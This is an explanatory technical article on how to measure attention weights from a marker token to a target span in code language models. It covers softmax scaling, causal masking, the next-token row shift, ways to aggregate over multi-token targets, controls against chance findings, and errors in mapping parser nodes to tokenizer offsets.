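# Measuring attention from marker tokens to target tokens in code language models, and the errors of token-position analysis

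## What is measured: tokens, attention weights, markers and targets

A code language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of source code and text to predict missing or following pieces of a program. Almost all such models are transformers, an architecture that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced for machine translation. Inside a transformer, each position in the input collects information from other positions, and the attention weights, which are numbers between 0 and 1, set how much it collects from each. Researchers who want to know what a model does with a piece of code often start with these weights, because common software libraries can return them and they are easy to read as one token attending to another.

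Researchers measure how much one token, the marker, attends to another, the target. If the target is a whole expression or comment, they add up the marker's attention weights over all its tokens, and the sum is called the attention mass. A single measurement is hard to interpret on its own, so they compare it across conditions. These can be versions of the input (such as with and without a misleading comment) or versions of the model (such as before and after further training).

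A four-line Python snippet makes a convenient example:

```python
if ready:
    run()
else:
    wait()
```

In this example, `else` is the marker and `if` is the target. Python's grammar pairs an `else` with the `if` above it at the same indentation. The question is whether a model attends from the `else` to that `if`.

### Tokens, layers and heads

A tokenizer converts the text from characters into subword tokens before the model receives it. These tokens come from a fixed vocabulary and may be whole words, parts of words or several symbols together. The split depends partly on spaces. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "Ralph", which is one token with a space in front of it and two tokens, "R" and "alph", without the space. The paper also notes that tokenizers which merge runs of whitespace produce single tokens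 that reveal the indentation, and indentation is part of Python's syntax. A programming language has its own units (keywords, identifiers, operators), called grammar tokens, and the tokenizer's boundaries need not match theirs. For the snippet, we assume a simple tokenizer that produces twelve tokens: `if`, `ready`, `:`, a newline with its indent, `run`, `()`, a newline, `else`, `:`, another newline with its indent, `wait` and `()`.

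The model turns each token into a vector, which a stack of layers updates in sequence. A standard layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel, each with its own learned parameters. Each head takes information from the vectors at some positions and adds it to the vectors at others. The original transformer's encoder had six layers with eight heads each, so it gives 48 attention weights for a single marker and target, while current models give hundreds.

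Some current models have attention weights in only some of their layers. In Qwen3.8-Next, one layer in four uses full attention, according to *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026). The other three use Gated DeltaNet, a recurrence that keeps a running summary of the preceding tokens in a matrix. *CRANE* (2026), a paper on code agents, reports 12 full-attention layers out of 48 in the older Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B. Measurements of marker-to-target attention in these models therefore cover only a quarter of the layers that move information between tokens.

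### The attention weight

In each head, every position produces three vectors by multiplying its current vector with three learned matrices. The query expresses what the position is looking for, the key is what other positions' queries get compared with, and the value is what the position hands over if another position attends to it. For a marker at position $i$ and a target at position $j$, the attention weight is

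$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_{l \in V(i)} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}$$

where $q_i$ is the marker's query, $k_j$ is the target's key, $d_k$ is the number of entries in a query or key, and $V(i)$ is the set of positions that the marker can see. The function that turns the scores into weights is the softmax. Vaswani and colleagues added the divisor because the dot products of long vectors tend to be large: if the entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance $d_k$. Without the divisor, they suspected, large scores would push the softmax into a region where training barely moves it.

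Papers differ in how they print the scaling in this formula. In *What Do They Capture?*, a study of the code model CodeBERT, Wan, Zhao and colleagues (2022) give the square root of the model's full vector size as the divisor. In *Benchmarking Language Models for Code Syntax Understanding*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2022) print no divisor. The difference is probably only in notation, since both groups analysed released models whose software fixes the scaling. But it matters when recomputing weights from stored queries and keys. In the original transformer, the full vector has 512 entries and a key has 64, so dividing by the square root of the full vector size would make every score about 2.8 times too small.

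The denominator is the sum of all the possible numerators, so the weights from one marker in one head add up to one. If one target gains weight, the others lose weight, even if nothing about them has changed. OpenAI's gpt-oss models are an exception. As *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) explains, their heads have a learned extra term in the denominator. The weights on real tokens therefore add up to less than one. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) describes this effect as a "skip" option, since part of the attention can go to no token at all.

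Software stores a head's attention weights as a matrix, with one row for each query and one column for each key. The row for `else` might look like the one below, which uses invented numbers.

| Key | `if` | `ready` | `:` | newline, indent | `run` | `()` | newline | `else` | `:` | newline, indent | `wait` | `()` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

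The marker-to-target weight is the first entry, 0.46. The ratio of two weights in the same row depends only on the difference between their scores. The weight on `if` is 7.7 times the weight on `ready`, so its score is higher by ln 7.7, or about 2.0. (With the wrong divisor from above, the same queries and keys would give a ratio of only about 2.) The marker also gives 0.24 to itself, which the formula allows. The target `if` is also the first token of the input, and first tokens often act as attention sinks, which receive much attention whatever the input contains. The high weight on `if` is therefore not enough to conclude that this head has found the matching `if`.

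A column of the attention matrix contains the weights from many different queries to one key. Unlike a row's sum, which is fixed, a column's sum can be anything from zero to the number of rows.

### What a marker can see

The row ends in four zeros because the example assumes a decoder, a model that generates text from left to right. In a decoder, a position can attend only to itself and to earlier positions. A mask enforces this by setting the scores of all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights exactly zero. An encoder, such as CodeBERT, has no such restriction, so every token attends to the whole sequence, and the row for `else` would have twelve weights above zero. Decoders are now the usual design for large language models, and *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for locating and changing a model's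 internal mechanisms, covers only decoders.

This difference determines which attention measurements are meaningful. Shen and colleagues built CodeSyntax, a benchmark of syntactic relations in Python and Java functions. One of its relations runs from `if` to `else`, with 11,024 instances in Python. For each instance, they took the weights that `if` gives to all the other tokens and checked whether the weight on `else` was among the highest. This is the reverse of the direction in the example here, and it works because the models they tested, including the code encoders CodeBERT and CuBERT, can attend to later tokens. In a decoder, the mask sets the weight from `if` to `else` to zero in every head of every layer, so the zero isn't evidence of what the model has learned about conditionals. In the snippet, `if` is the first token, so it can attend only to itself and its weight on itself must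 be 1.

So applying a relation from an encoder study to a decoder requires reversing it, so that the later token becomes the marker. The encoder results do not carry over to the reversed relation. For example, a CodeBERT head that attends from `if` to `else` is not evidence that a decoder has a head that attends from `else` to `if`.

"Earlier" here means earlier in the token sequence, which is not always earlier in the file. When a code editor asks a model to fill a gap in the middle of a file, the prompt usually puts the text from below the gap before the point where the model starts writing, so the model can attend to those lines too. They can change the output a great deal. In *Solution or Skeleton?*, Zhang, Yu and Zhang (2026) asked several code models to complete a function with an unfinished function below the gap. The share of tasks on which Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B opened with a placeholder,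 such as a comment reading "Your code here", rose from 1.2% to between 27.4% and 49.4%, depending on the function.

Some decoders further restrict which tokens a head can attend to. In gpt-oss, layers with full attention alternate with layers where a head can attend only to a window of recent tokens. A marker can therefore attend to a target far before it in one layer but not in the next.

### What people hope to learn from it

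Some early studies tested whether attention follows syntax. Wan and colleagues counted how often a high attention weight in CodeBERT joined two non-adjacent tokens with the same parent in the program's syntax tree, and concluded that attention aligns strongly with syntax. In the same year, Shen and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about CodeBERT using a harder test, which checked whether one particular token ranks near the top of another token's row in the attention matrix. Both methods are reasonable, but they can lead to quite different conclusions from the same kind of matrix.

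Other researchers study whether a comment or nearby unfinished code affects what a model writes. Zhang and colleagues placed either a complete function or a stub above the task and kept everything else the same. With the stub, 20 of 24 models put off writing the code on at least 96% of tasks. With the complete function, all but one did so on 7.9% or fewer. To find out how the stub gets copied, Zhang and colleagues looked for the heads with the most attention from a marker to a target. The marker was the position where the model's output is determined, and the target was the whole body of the neighbouring function.

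Attention is also measured for security purposes, to see whether a model attends to the statement that contains a flaw or is distracted by variable names. In *Post-hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding*, Rong, Yadavally and Nguyen (2026) used Java programs in their original form and in obfuscated versions that behave identically but have, for instance, meaningless names or dead code. On one set of tasks about program output, obfuscation reduced the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 76.5% to 64.0%. In a third condition, they tried to counter this drop by steering the model's attention towards the parts of the program that determine its output. They also tried the method on detecting buffer overflows.

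Attention may also show whether a model reacts to a trigger, a token that switches some behaviour on. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) gives the clearest example, though it uses tiny single-layer models on an artificial task rather than code models. The trigger serves as the marker. At every other position, the head puts nearly all of its attention on the first token, with little variation across 1,000 test examples.

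These questions are all about what a model knows or does, but an attention weight shows only where a particular head in a particular layer attends from a particular position. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) distinguishes where a head reads from what it moves. The attention map shows where it reads and is easy to plot, while what it moves depends on the value vectors, which are much harder to interpret. A weight of 0.46 from `else` to `if` could come from a head that matches conditionals, but also from one that attends to the first token, to the token seven places back, or to any keyword.

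In the higher layers, the vector at a position also contains information about other tokens, added by earlier heads. A head in layer 10 that attends from `else` to `run` may be picking up information about `if` that an earlier head added at that position. Low attention to the target is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores it. Attention weights also don't show whether the attention influences the output, which takes an intervention to test.

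### Other names for the two roles

"Marker token" is not a standard term, so searching for it will miss most of the relevant work. Many papers use "query" and "key", while others use names that fit their own experiment. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), which studies codewords in artificial text rather than source code, measures from a "query-read position" to a "KEY position" and sums the weights over the codeword, exactly as for an attention mass. *TokenScope* (2026), a tool for inspecting code models, displays "attention source tokens" and "attending tokens". PyTorch's reference page for *MultiheadAttention* uses its own terms.

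| Work | Marker (query) | Target (key) |
|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues | destination | source |
| Shen and colleagues | head | dependent |
| Zhang and colleagues | decision position | neighbour's body |
| *Spectral Probe-Circuits* | query-read position | KEY position |
| *TokenScope* | attending token | attention source token |
| PyTorch | target | source |

Elhage and colleagues use "source" for the token that information comes from. Information flows from the key to the query, so the source is the token being attended to. The term is confusing because it could also suggest the marker, where the attention starts, or source code. PyTorch's "target" is more confusing because it refers to the query side, the opposite of the target token defined above. The word makes sense for translation, where queries from the sentence being written search the sentence being translated, but it is also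 used when both sides are the same text. In *TokenScope*, the "target" is whichever token the user has selected, and that token can play either role. "Head" in Shen and colleagues is a term from grammar, unrelated to attention heads.

Confusing the names of the two token positions can easily lead to misreading the attention matrix. TransformerLens, a library for studying the internals of language models, orders the axes as batch, head, query position, key position, and its page *transformer_lens.ActivationCache* describes keeping track of indexes as "the biggest footgun and source of bugs". Papers can use the opposite order in their notation. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) draws its attention patterns with one row per destination, but writes the weights in its formulas with the source index first.

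Counting positions from zero, `else` is at 7 and `if` is at 0, so in a matrix `A` with queries as rows, the weight in the example is `A[7, 0]`. If the indices are swapped, a decoder gives zero, which hints at the mistake, but an encoder gives an ordinary-looking weight, the one from `if` to `else`. Two checks catch most such mistakes. Each row should sum to one (except in gpt-oss), and in a decoder every entry above the diagonal should be zero, which gives the lower triangle that TransformerLens' *Main Demo Notebook* shows for GPT-2. Only the sums can be checked in an encoder, and it is worth checking that the columns don't all sum to one as well, since the row sums would then not reveal swapped axes.

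## Choosing the marker and the target

In the `if`/`else` snippet, the grammar seems to determine which tokens to compare. Most research questions leave more of that choice to the researcher. To find out whether a comment misleads a model, for example, researchers have to choose which token to measure attention from and which part of the comment to measure it to. They usually choose these positions in one of four ways, each of which assumes something about where in the sequence the model does the relevant computation.

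### Ways of picking positions

Studies of syntax often start with a keyword and take its partner from the parse tree, as Shen and colleagues did for `if` and `else`. A parser can find thousands of such pairs automatically. These studies assume that if a model tracks the relation, it does so between the two tokens that the grammar pairs. But a model may store information about the condition on the colon after it, and the `else` could then attend to that colon rather than to the `if`.

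Another option is to average over all tokens of a category, such as newlines, operators or identifiers. This gives plenty of data, but it assumes that a head treats all members of the category alike. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which studies a language model not specific to code, describes several heads in one layer that attend to newlines, brackets and other punctuation. One reaches many tokens back, while others reach only a few. For a short-range head, an average over all earlier newlines would mix the one or two that it attends to with many that it does not.

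Researchers can also insert their own string, such as a misleading comment or a trigger. In a decoder, the string can't attend to anything after it, so its effect on later code has to be measured with the string as the target. For example, *On the Semantic and Syntactic Information Encoded in Proto-Tokens* (2026) had a frozen model reconstruct ordinary text from learned input vectors, and measured the attention to one of these vectors from the other positions. This attention was strongest from early positions and tended to fall for later ones, so the choice of marker affects the result.

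Besides making the change the researchers intended, inserted text moves all later tokens further from the start and takes some of their attention regardless of its content. A neutral string of the same length in the same place controls for both effects.

If the question is about the model's output, the natural marker is the last token before the prediction, which Zhang and colleagues used as their decision position. This choice assumes that the model collects the relevant information at that position, rather than at an earlier token that the last one then attends to.

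### The next-token shift

In a decoder, the vector at position $t$ produces the prediction for position $t+1$, so the attention used to predict a token is in the row of the token before it. In the snippet, `else` is at position 7, so row 6 measures the attention used to predict `else`, while row 7 measures the attention from `else`, which is used to predict the next token.

| Question | Row | Token at that position | Token predicted there |
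|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model attend to `if` while writing `else`? | 6 | newline | `else` |
| Does the model attend to `if` from `else`? | 7 | `else` | `:` |

Row 6 contains no information about the `else`. The row would be the same if the next token were `print`, because the model computes it before the next token exists. Programs compared on this row therefore have to differ before position 7. For example, `with ready:` is also valid Python, but no `else` can follow it. If a head attends to position 0 just as strongly in this version, its attention probably has little to do with whether an `else` is possible.

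In row 7, the model has already received the `else` and only has to predict the colon, which hardly requires the `if`. Attention from `else` to `if` can still matter for later tokens, because when the model predicts `wait` at position 9, it can attend to position 7 and use the information collected there.

The weight on `else` shows which of the two rows a tool has returned. In row 7 this weight was 0.24 in the invented example, while in row 6 the mask makes it zero. If the row labelled `else` has zero weight on `else`, it is the row from which the model predicted `else`.

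The best evidence that the shift matters comes from translation models. *Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2020) used attention to match each translated word to its source word. Earlier work had used the attention row that produces the translated word. This paper used the row one step later, when that word is the input, and the error rate fell by 7.0 to 10.2 percentage points on three language pairs.

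But they also changed the layer, and the two choices depend on each other. In their six-layer German-to-English model, layer 3 best matched the input word and layer 5 the output word. When they averaged over all layers, the later row did worse than the earlier one on all three language pairs, with an error rate of 55.1% instead of 21.2% for French and English. So neither row is correct in general, even within one model. Code models also compute each row before the next token exists, but there is no evidence here that the same layers would be right for them.

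*Accurate Online Posterior Alignments for Principled Lexically-Constrained Decoding* (2022) points out that waiting one step makes it harder to force particular words into a translation while the model is still generating it. An analysis of finished code doesn't have this problem.

The shift may also explain some contradictory descriptions of language models' internal features. Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues these features, has two automatically generated labels for one feature of Gemma-2-27B. One label is control-flow keywords such as `if` and `else`, and the other is long runs of leading whitespace. Both could be right if the feature is active on the indentation and makes a keyword more likely as the next token.

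### Targets longer than one token

A condition, a comment or a function body covers several tokens, so there are at least four ways to measure attention to it. Suppose the target is the line `if ready:`, and the invented row for `else` gives its three tokens weights of 0.46, 0.06 and 0.04. The weight on the first token is 0.46, the weight on the last is 0.04, the largest weight is 0.46, and the sum is 0.56. Choosing the first token instead of the last changes the result by a factor of more than 11.

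Measuring attention to the target's first token favours heads that attend to the start of a line or block. If the target is at the top of the input, its first token may also be an attention sink. In a decoder, the last token is the only one in the span that can contain information about all of it, so it is a sensible choice for testing whether the model has summarised the span. But the last token of a condition or call is often a colon or a bracket, which some heads attend to in any program.

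Taking the largest weight on any token in the target suits heads that pick out one word, such as the variable in a condition. This measure favours long targets, which have more chances to contain a token with a high weight. Summing the weights over the whole target favours long targets more directly, because every extra token adds to the sum. The sum is the best choice when researchers don't know which part of the target matters, as with the neighbouring function in Zhang and colleagues' study, provided they account for length.

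Markers can be longer than one token too. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a tool for exploring attention heads, describes a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that attends between the parts of a split word, for example from "ability" to "interpret". The last token of a long variable name may likewise put much of its attention within the name. It is still usually the better marker, because it's the first position at which a decoder has received the full name.

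### Closing parentheses in CodeLlama

In *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion*, Miller, Rai and Yao (2025) used the last token before the prediction as the marker. They gave CodeLlama-7b 168 prompts, each with a comment and an unfinished line such as `print(str(str(12`, which needs three closing parentheses. CodeLlama has single tokens for two, three and four closing parentheses, so the whole answer is one token. The token at the marker position is a digit in this prompt but a closing bracket in others.

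The model was right on all prompts that needed two or four parentheses and on 76.2% of those that needed three. The prompts it got wrong all had nine to eleven opening parentheses, so the errors may come from the difficulty of counting that many rather than from needing three.

Miller and colleagues chose which heads to study by calculating how much each head's output favoured the correct token over one with a parenthesis too few. Only then did they plot the attention of the heads that contributed most. For two parentheses, these were head 0 in layer 30 (L30H0) and head 24 in layer 27 (L27H24). From the same marker, both attended mainly to the function name of the innermost call that was still open. Despite this similar attention, L30H0 promoted the correct number of parentheses in all three groups, while L27H24 always promoted two, which made the prediction worse when the answer was three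 or four.

*Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on seven models, found that L30H0 alone picked the right number of parentheses almost 100% of the time, compared with 96% for the full model. Its main target was again the name of an unclosed function. Another head in the same layer, L30H16, attended to the unclosed opening parenthesis. A parser pairs a closing parenthesis with the opening one, so researchers who took their target from the parse tree could have found L30H16 and missed L30H0, the most reliable head in the model.

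Both studies used short, templated prompts that often repeat the same function name. It's not clear whether these heads do the same in ordinary programs.

### Completion points in Java files

In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) parsed real Java files and collected places where StarCoder2 models had to fill in one of nine kinds of token, including identifiers, string literals, arithmetic operators, closing brackets and line endings. They hid the token, added the special tokens that StarCoder2's training used to mark gaps, and limited the input to 256 tokens. In these prompts, the last token before the prediction is normally one of the special tokens rather than a piece of code.

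They kept the whole attention matrix of every head instead of choosing a marker and a target within these inputs. They compressed the matrices with a model designed for images and grouped similar ones. A classifier then used the groups to predict whether StarCoder2's answer was correct. Half of the answers were correct, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The classifier reached just over 70% for line endings in the largest model, but only 55% to 60% for identifiers, string literals and boolean literals.

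For comparison, Katzy and colleagues also hid random stretches of code, and the classifier did about as well on these as on identifiers. Selecting identifiers from the parse tree therefore didn't make the attention more informative, at least for this classifier. This may be partly because identifiers are too broad a category. The researchers acknowledge that their tasks may miss differences between the first token of an identifier and the later ones. To predict the first token of `maxRetryCount`, a model has to select a variable, whereas the later tokens mostly complete its name.

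A second comparison used random tokens instead of code. Most of the attention structure disappeared, including some square patterns common with real code, but one of the plotted heads still produced a pattern much like those from real programs. A pattern that appears with random tokens can't be evidence that the head has recognised something in the code.

They also switched off heads that the classifier had relied on. For line endings in the largest model, this produced a net gain of up to 271 correct answers in 2,000 attempts. Switching off too many heads made all the correct answers wrong.

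### What TokenScope records

*TokenScope* records data while a model writes code, so users can choose positions afterwards. For each generated token, it stores the probability, the rank among the alternatives, several measures of uncertainty and the attention weights. It can show the weights for each head or averaged over heads. Users can also replace a token, for instance `return` with `print`, and let the model continue from there. This can change only the attention rows from the new token onwards, so the row that produced the original token stays the same.

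The paper describes a weight as going from one token to another, but it also says the tool stores attention at the step that generates a token. The attention row available at that step belongs to the previous token. Users should therefore check whether a token has any weight on itself before they interpret its row.

The tool's "attention mass" is not the quantity defined earlier, which runs from one marker to a target span. It measures how much attention a token receives from all later tokens:

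$$AM_h(t_i) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j=i+1}^{N} A_h(j,i)$$

Here $N$ is the number of generated tokens and $A_h(j,i)$ is the weight from token $j$ to token $i$ in head $h$. The divisor is the same for every token, although more later tokens can attend to an early token than to a late one. In an output of 101 tokens where two tokens each receive 0.1 from every later token, the one at position 1 scores 0.1 and the one at position 91 scores 0.01. Low scores near the end of a function are thus partly due to the formula.

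Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Critical Token-Aware Retrieval for Repository-Level Code Generation*, average only the five largest attention weights that a token receives from later positions. They argue that averaging all the weights would dilute the few strong connections. However, a token that receives five strong weights can then score the same as one that receives fifty.

*TokenScope* can also add up its measurements over expressions, statements, lines or blocks of Python. If a token overlaps several elements of the syntax tree, it counts towards the one with the highest priority, and identifiers rank above delimiters. A token that combines a bracket with part of a name would therefore count as an identifier, and any attention it received because of the bracket would count towards the identifier.

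### Fixing the choices in advance

The largest StarCoder2 model has 1,920 attention heads. If each irrelevant head had a 1% chance of showing a high weight between two given positions, about 19 would do so. With two possible rows and four ways of measuring a longer target, there are 15,360 combinations, and about 150 would look interesting by chance. Researchers who look at the attention maps before choosing the positions, layers and heads can nearly always find something that fits their hypothesis.

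They can avoid this by selecting heads and layers with a criterion that doesn't involve the attention they want to report. Miller and colleagues selected heads by their effect on the output. Chen and colleagues selected layers by how well two models, trained to translate in opposite directions, agreed on a separate set of sentences. They chose layer 3, which was also the best layer on the test set. Looking through attention maps is still a good way to find hypotheses, as long as they are tested on new programs.

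Researchers should choose the controls at the same time, since it's just as easy to find a convenient control afterwards. A control target is a token that resembles the real target but lacks the relation in question. The following program contains one:

```python
for job in jobs:
    if job.ready:
        if job.cached:
            load(job)
    else:
        wait(job)
```

The `else` belongs to the outer `if`, so the inner `if` is the control target. Indenting the last two lines by one more level swaps these roles, and the only change before the `else` is the whitespace in front of it. A head that follows the grammar should then switch from the outer `if` to the inner one, while a head that always attends to the nearest `if` should attend to the inner one in both versions.

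The marker can also have a control, such as the word `else` in a comment, where it has no partner. If this `else` attends to the `if` as strongly as a real one does, the head is probably reacting to the word. *CSP-Atlas* (2026) applies the same idea to neurons in a small Python model, to separate those that respond to a real `for` loop from those that respond to the word "for" alone.

Several control markers are better than one. In ordinary text about a trip to Zambia, Luger and colleagues found a head that attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a" with a weight of 0.87, because an earlier head had stored information about Zambia at the "a". The weight fell to 0.08 when they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", but the median weight for the other 51 African countries was 0.27. Comparing only "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" would therefore exaggerate the usual effect of naming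 a different country.

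## From source code to token indices

An attention matrix has numbered rows and columns but no labels. To look up the weight from `else` to `if`, researchers need to know their token indices, say 7 and 0. They can find these by hand in a four-line snippet, but for a study of thousands of programs they need code that converts a source location into a list of token indices. Mistakes in this code rarely cause a crash, because any two valid indices return some weight.

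### The conversion

A parser turns source code into a syntax tree, and each node of the tree has a start and an end in the text. The tokenizer splits the same text without consulting the tree. The link between the two is the offset mapping, a table of the start and end character of each subword token. Hugging Face, a company whose open-source libraries many studies use, offers this table for what it calls fast tokenizers, which keep track of the text behind every token, as Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation* explains. The conversion has four steps:

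1. Parse the source and find the node.
2. Take the node's start and end, counted in characters from the beginning of the text.
3. Tokenize exactly the same text and request the offset mapping.
4. Keep every token that overlaps the node's range.

The last step takes one line of Python:

```python
def token_indices(node_start, node_end, offsets):
    return [i for i, (start, end) in enumerate(offsets)
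            if start < node_end and end > node_start]
```

An end is the position just after the last character, so a token from 0 to 2 covers characters 0 and 1. The `if`/`else` snippet has these offsets, if the space before `ready` belongs to the same token as the word:

| Index | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | `if` | space, `ready` | `:` | newline, indent | `run` | `()` | newline | `else` | `:` | newline, indent | `wait` | `()` |
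| Start | 0 | 2 | 8 | 9 | 14 | 17 | 19 | 20 | 24 | 25 | 30 | 34 |
| End | 2 | 8 | 9 | 14 | 17 | 19 | 20 | 24 | 25 | 30 | 34 | 36 |

The parser places the condition `ready` at offsets 3 to 8. Only token 1 overlaps this range, since `if` ends before offset 3 and the colon starts at offset 8, so the function returns `[1]`.

Python's built-in `ast` module has no node for the keyword `else`. Its node for the `if` statement covers the whole statement, from the `if` to character 36, so the function would return all twelve tokens, including the marker. Parsers such as Tree-sitter avoid this problem by giving each keyword its own node.

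The indices are valid only for the tokenizer that produced them. In *TOKDRIFT*, Li, Deng and Nie (2025) compared the vocabularies of 19 open models and found that even models from the same family, such as Llama 3 and Llama 4, often share less than half of their vocabulary. Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Coder are an exception, because their developers reused the tokenizer.

### Why grammar tokens and subword tokens disagree

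A programming language defines its tokens by rule. In Python or Java, `x+1` is always an identifier, an operator and a number, and extra spaces between them make no difference. A subword tokenizer joins characters that often occur together in its training text, which includes a lot of ordinary prose. For example, Li and colleagues show that `.factorial` becomes `.factor` and `ial`. Adding a space after the dot doesn't change the program's meaning, but it changes the tokens to `.` and ` factorial`.

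Suppose the target is the method name. With the space, the target is a single token that contains essentially only the name. Without the space, the overlap rule returns both `.factor` and `ial`, so the target includes the dot. A head that attends to the dot in any method call would appear to attend to the name, but only in the version without the space. Both versions have two tokens here, so comparing sequence lengths wouldn't reveal the problem.

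Adding the space also corrected the model's translation of the program. Without the space, the model named the factorial function `comb` and later referred to it as `combin`.

To find out how common such changes are, Li and colleagues tested nine models (three sizes each of Llama 3, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder) on fixing bugs, summarising code, and translating between Java and Python. They wrote 24 rewrite rules that keep a program's meaning. Six change the naming style, for instance from `sortedLst` to `sorted_lst`, and 18 add a space between two grammar tokens. They applied one rule at a time and used tests to check the model's answers before and after. For summaries, the model wrote code from its own description, and the tests ran on that code.

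Li and colleagues mainly measure the share of altered programs on which the outcome flipped between correct and incorrect. For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the most accurate of the nine models, 6.09% of outcomes flipped on average, with averages of 5.71% for the spacing rules and 8.27% for the naming rules. The highest rate under a single rule was 60%. Each rule was run separately on each benchmark, so this extreme value may come from a benchmark on which the rule altered only a few programs.

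Accuracy alone wouldn't show much of this, because gains and losses cancel. Adding a space between a dot and an identifier was among the spacing rules with the highest flip rates across the models, but it changed Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's accuracy by only 0.13 percentage points in each language, a net difference of one program. The same rule reduced the 8B Llama model's accuracy on Java from 43.15% to 36.82%.

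It's less clear that token boundaries cause the flips, because the rewritten code also looks unusual. In Java code on GitHub, Li and colleagues found empty parentheses with a space inside only 0.14% as often as without one. Better evidence comes from the naming rules, under which 10.57% of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's outcomes flipped when the tokenizer divided an identifier differently, compared with 6.58% when it did not. But the two groups contain different programs. Long programs have more identifiers that can change, and they may be harder anyway.

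The study did not measure attention, but its results are a reason not to add a space after every dot to give each method name its own token. Researchers who did this would be measuring attention on code that the model may handle differently from the original.

### Tokens that straddle a boundary

A token such as `.factor` crosses the boundary between two grammar tokens. Punctuation produces many such tokens. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the two parentheses, the colon and the newline after `main` form a single token. GitHub user liuslnlp (2024) gives a C++ example in *How to allow the merging of consecutive newline tokens \n when training*. Llama 3's tokenizer splits `#include <set>` followed by five newlines into four tokens, the last of which contains the `>` and all five newlines.

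The algorithm above keeps a token if any of its characters are in the node's range. Li and colleagues do much the same when they compare tokens before and after a rewrite, taking the shortest run of subword tokens that covers the relevant grammar tokens. A stricter rule, which keeps only tokens that lie wholly inside the range, would reduce `factorial` to `ial` and find no token for the colon after `main()`. Dividing a token's attention evenly among its characters isn't a good solution either. It would assign six sevenths of the weight on `.factor` to the name, but the model computes one weight for the whole token and none for individual characters.

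Keeping these tokens means the measurement includes some attention to the target's neighbours. Researchers should flag each example in which a selected token has characters other than whitespace outside the node's range, and report the results with and without the flagged examples. Dropping the flagged examples entirely would bias the sample towards code with generous spacing and short names. However, researchers should exclude a pair if its marker and target share a token. In `run()`, the opening and closing parentheses are both in token 5, so the weight from one to the other is the token's attention to itself.

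Token boundaries can also differ between two versions of a program. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the spacing rules altered a program in 12,804 cases. In 3,489 of them (27%), the tokenizer split the grammar tokens next to the new space differently, not counting the boundary that the space itself created. The token indices therefore have to be recomputed for every version, however small the edit.

### Spaces, repeated names and bytes

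Tokenizers differ in whether a token's offsets, the character range it covers, include the space at its start. A forum post, *Qwen tokenizer, omit Ġ from offset_mapping*, concerns a Qwen3 tokenizer whose offsets include this space, which the tokenizer displays as Ġ. According to an issue reproduced in Lightrun's *huggingface transformers word offsets of some fast tokenizers are not compatible with*, some tokenizers include leading spaces, some exclude them, and some have a setting, `trim_offsets`, that controls this.

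The overlap rule works in either case, but other rules may not. Some code looks for a token that starts exactly where the node starts. With the space excluded, it finds the token for `ready` at 3. With the space included, the token starts at 2 and the search fails, so the same script can work for one model and return nothing for another. Excluding spaces causes a different problem if the target is Python's indentation, because a token made only of whitespace can have an empty range. According to the release notes reproduced in NewReleases' *github huggingface/tokenizers rust-v0.9.0*, the library left whitespace out of the offsets because including it was unintuitive, although the whitespace remained part of the token.

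Searching the source for a string is the easiest way to find a target, but it fails when the string repeats. In the previous section's program with two `if` statements, Python's `source.find("if")` returns the position of the outer `if`, which is the real target. A researcher who runs the same search for the control target, the inner `if`, gets the outer one again. The target and the control then have identical attention, and the researcher concludes that the head's attention doesn't depend on the grammar. Printing the text of the selected token doesn't reveal the error, since the text is `if` both times.

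Text search is even less reliable for names. A search for `job` in that program returns six matches, one of which is part of `jobs`. Taking the last match instead of the first only changes which cases go wrong. Researchers should use the position of the parser's node or, for a comment or trigger they insert themselves, record the position when they insert it.

Searching the list of token ids instead of the text can miss a string, because the string can tokenize differently on its own than in context. If `.factorial` is tokenized as `.factor`, `ial`, a search for the tokens of `factorial` alone won't match it, because the first token contains a dot.

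The parser and the tokenizer may also count in different units. Tree-sitter gives positions in bytes, and Python's `ast` module gives a line number and a column in bytes, while the offset mapping that Python users receive is in characters. The two agree for plain English text and standard code symbols, so the error appears only after an accented letter, a Chinese comment or an emoji:

```python
name = "café"
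if name:
```

The `é` takes two bytes in UTF-8, the usual encoding, so the `if` runs from character 14 to 16 but from byte 15 to 17. A script that treats the byte positions as character positions selects `f` and the space after it. The overlap rule then returns the tokens `if` and ` name`, because ` name` begins with that space. The result looks plausible, and the offset grows with each non-ASCII character in the file. A comment with twenty Chinese characters, which take three bytes each, shifts every later position by another forty.

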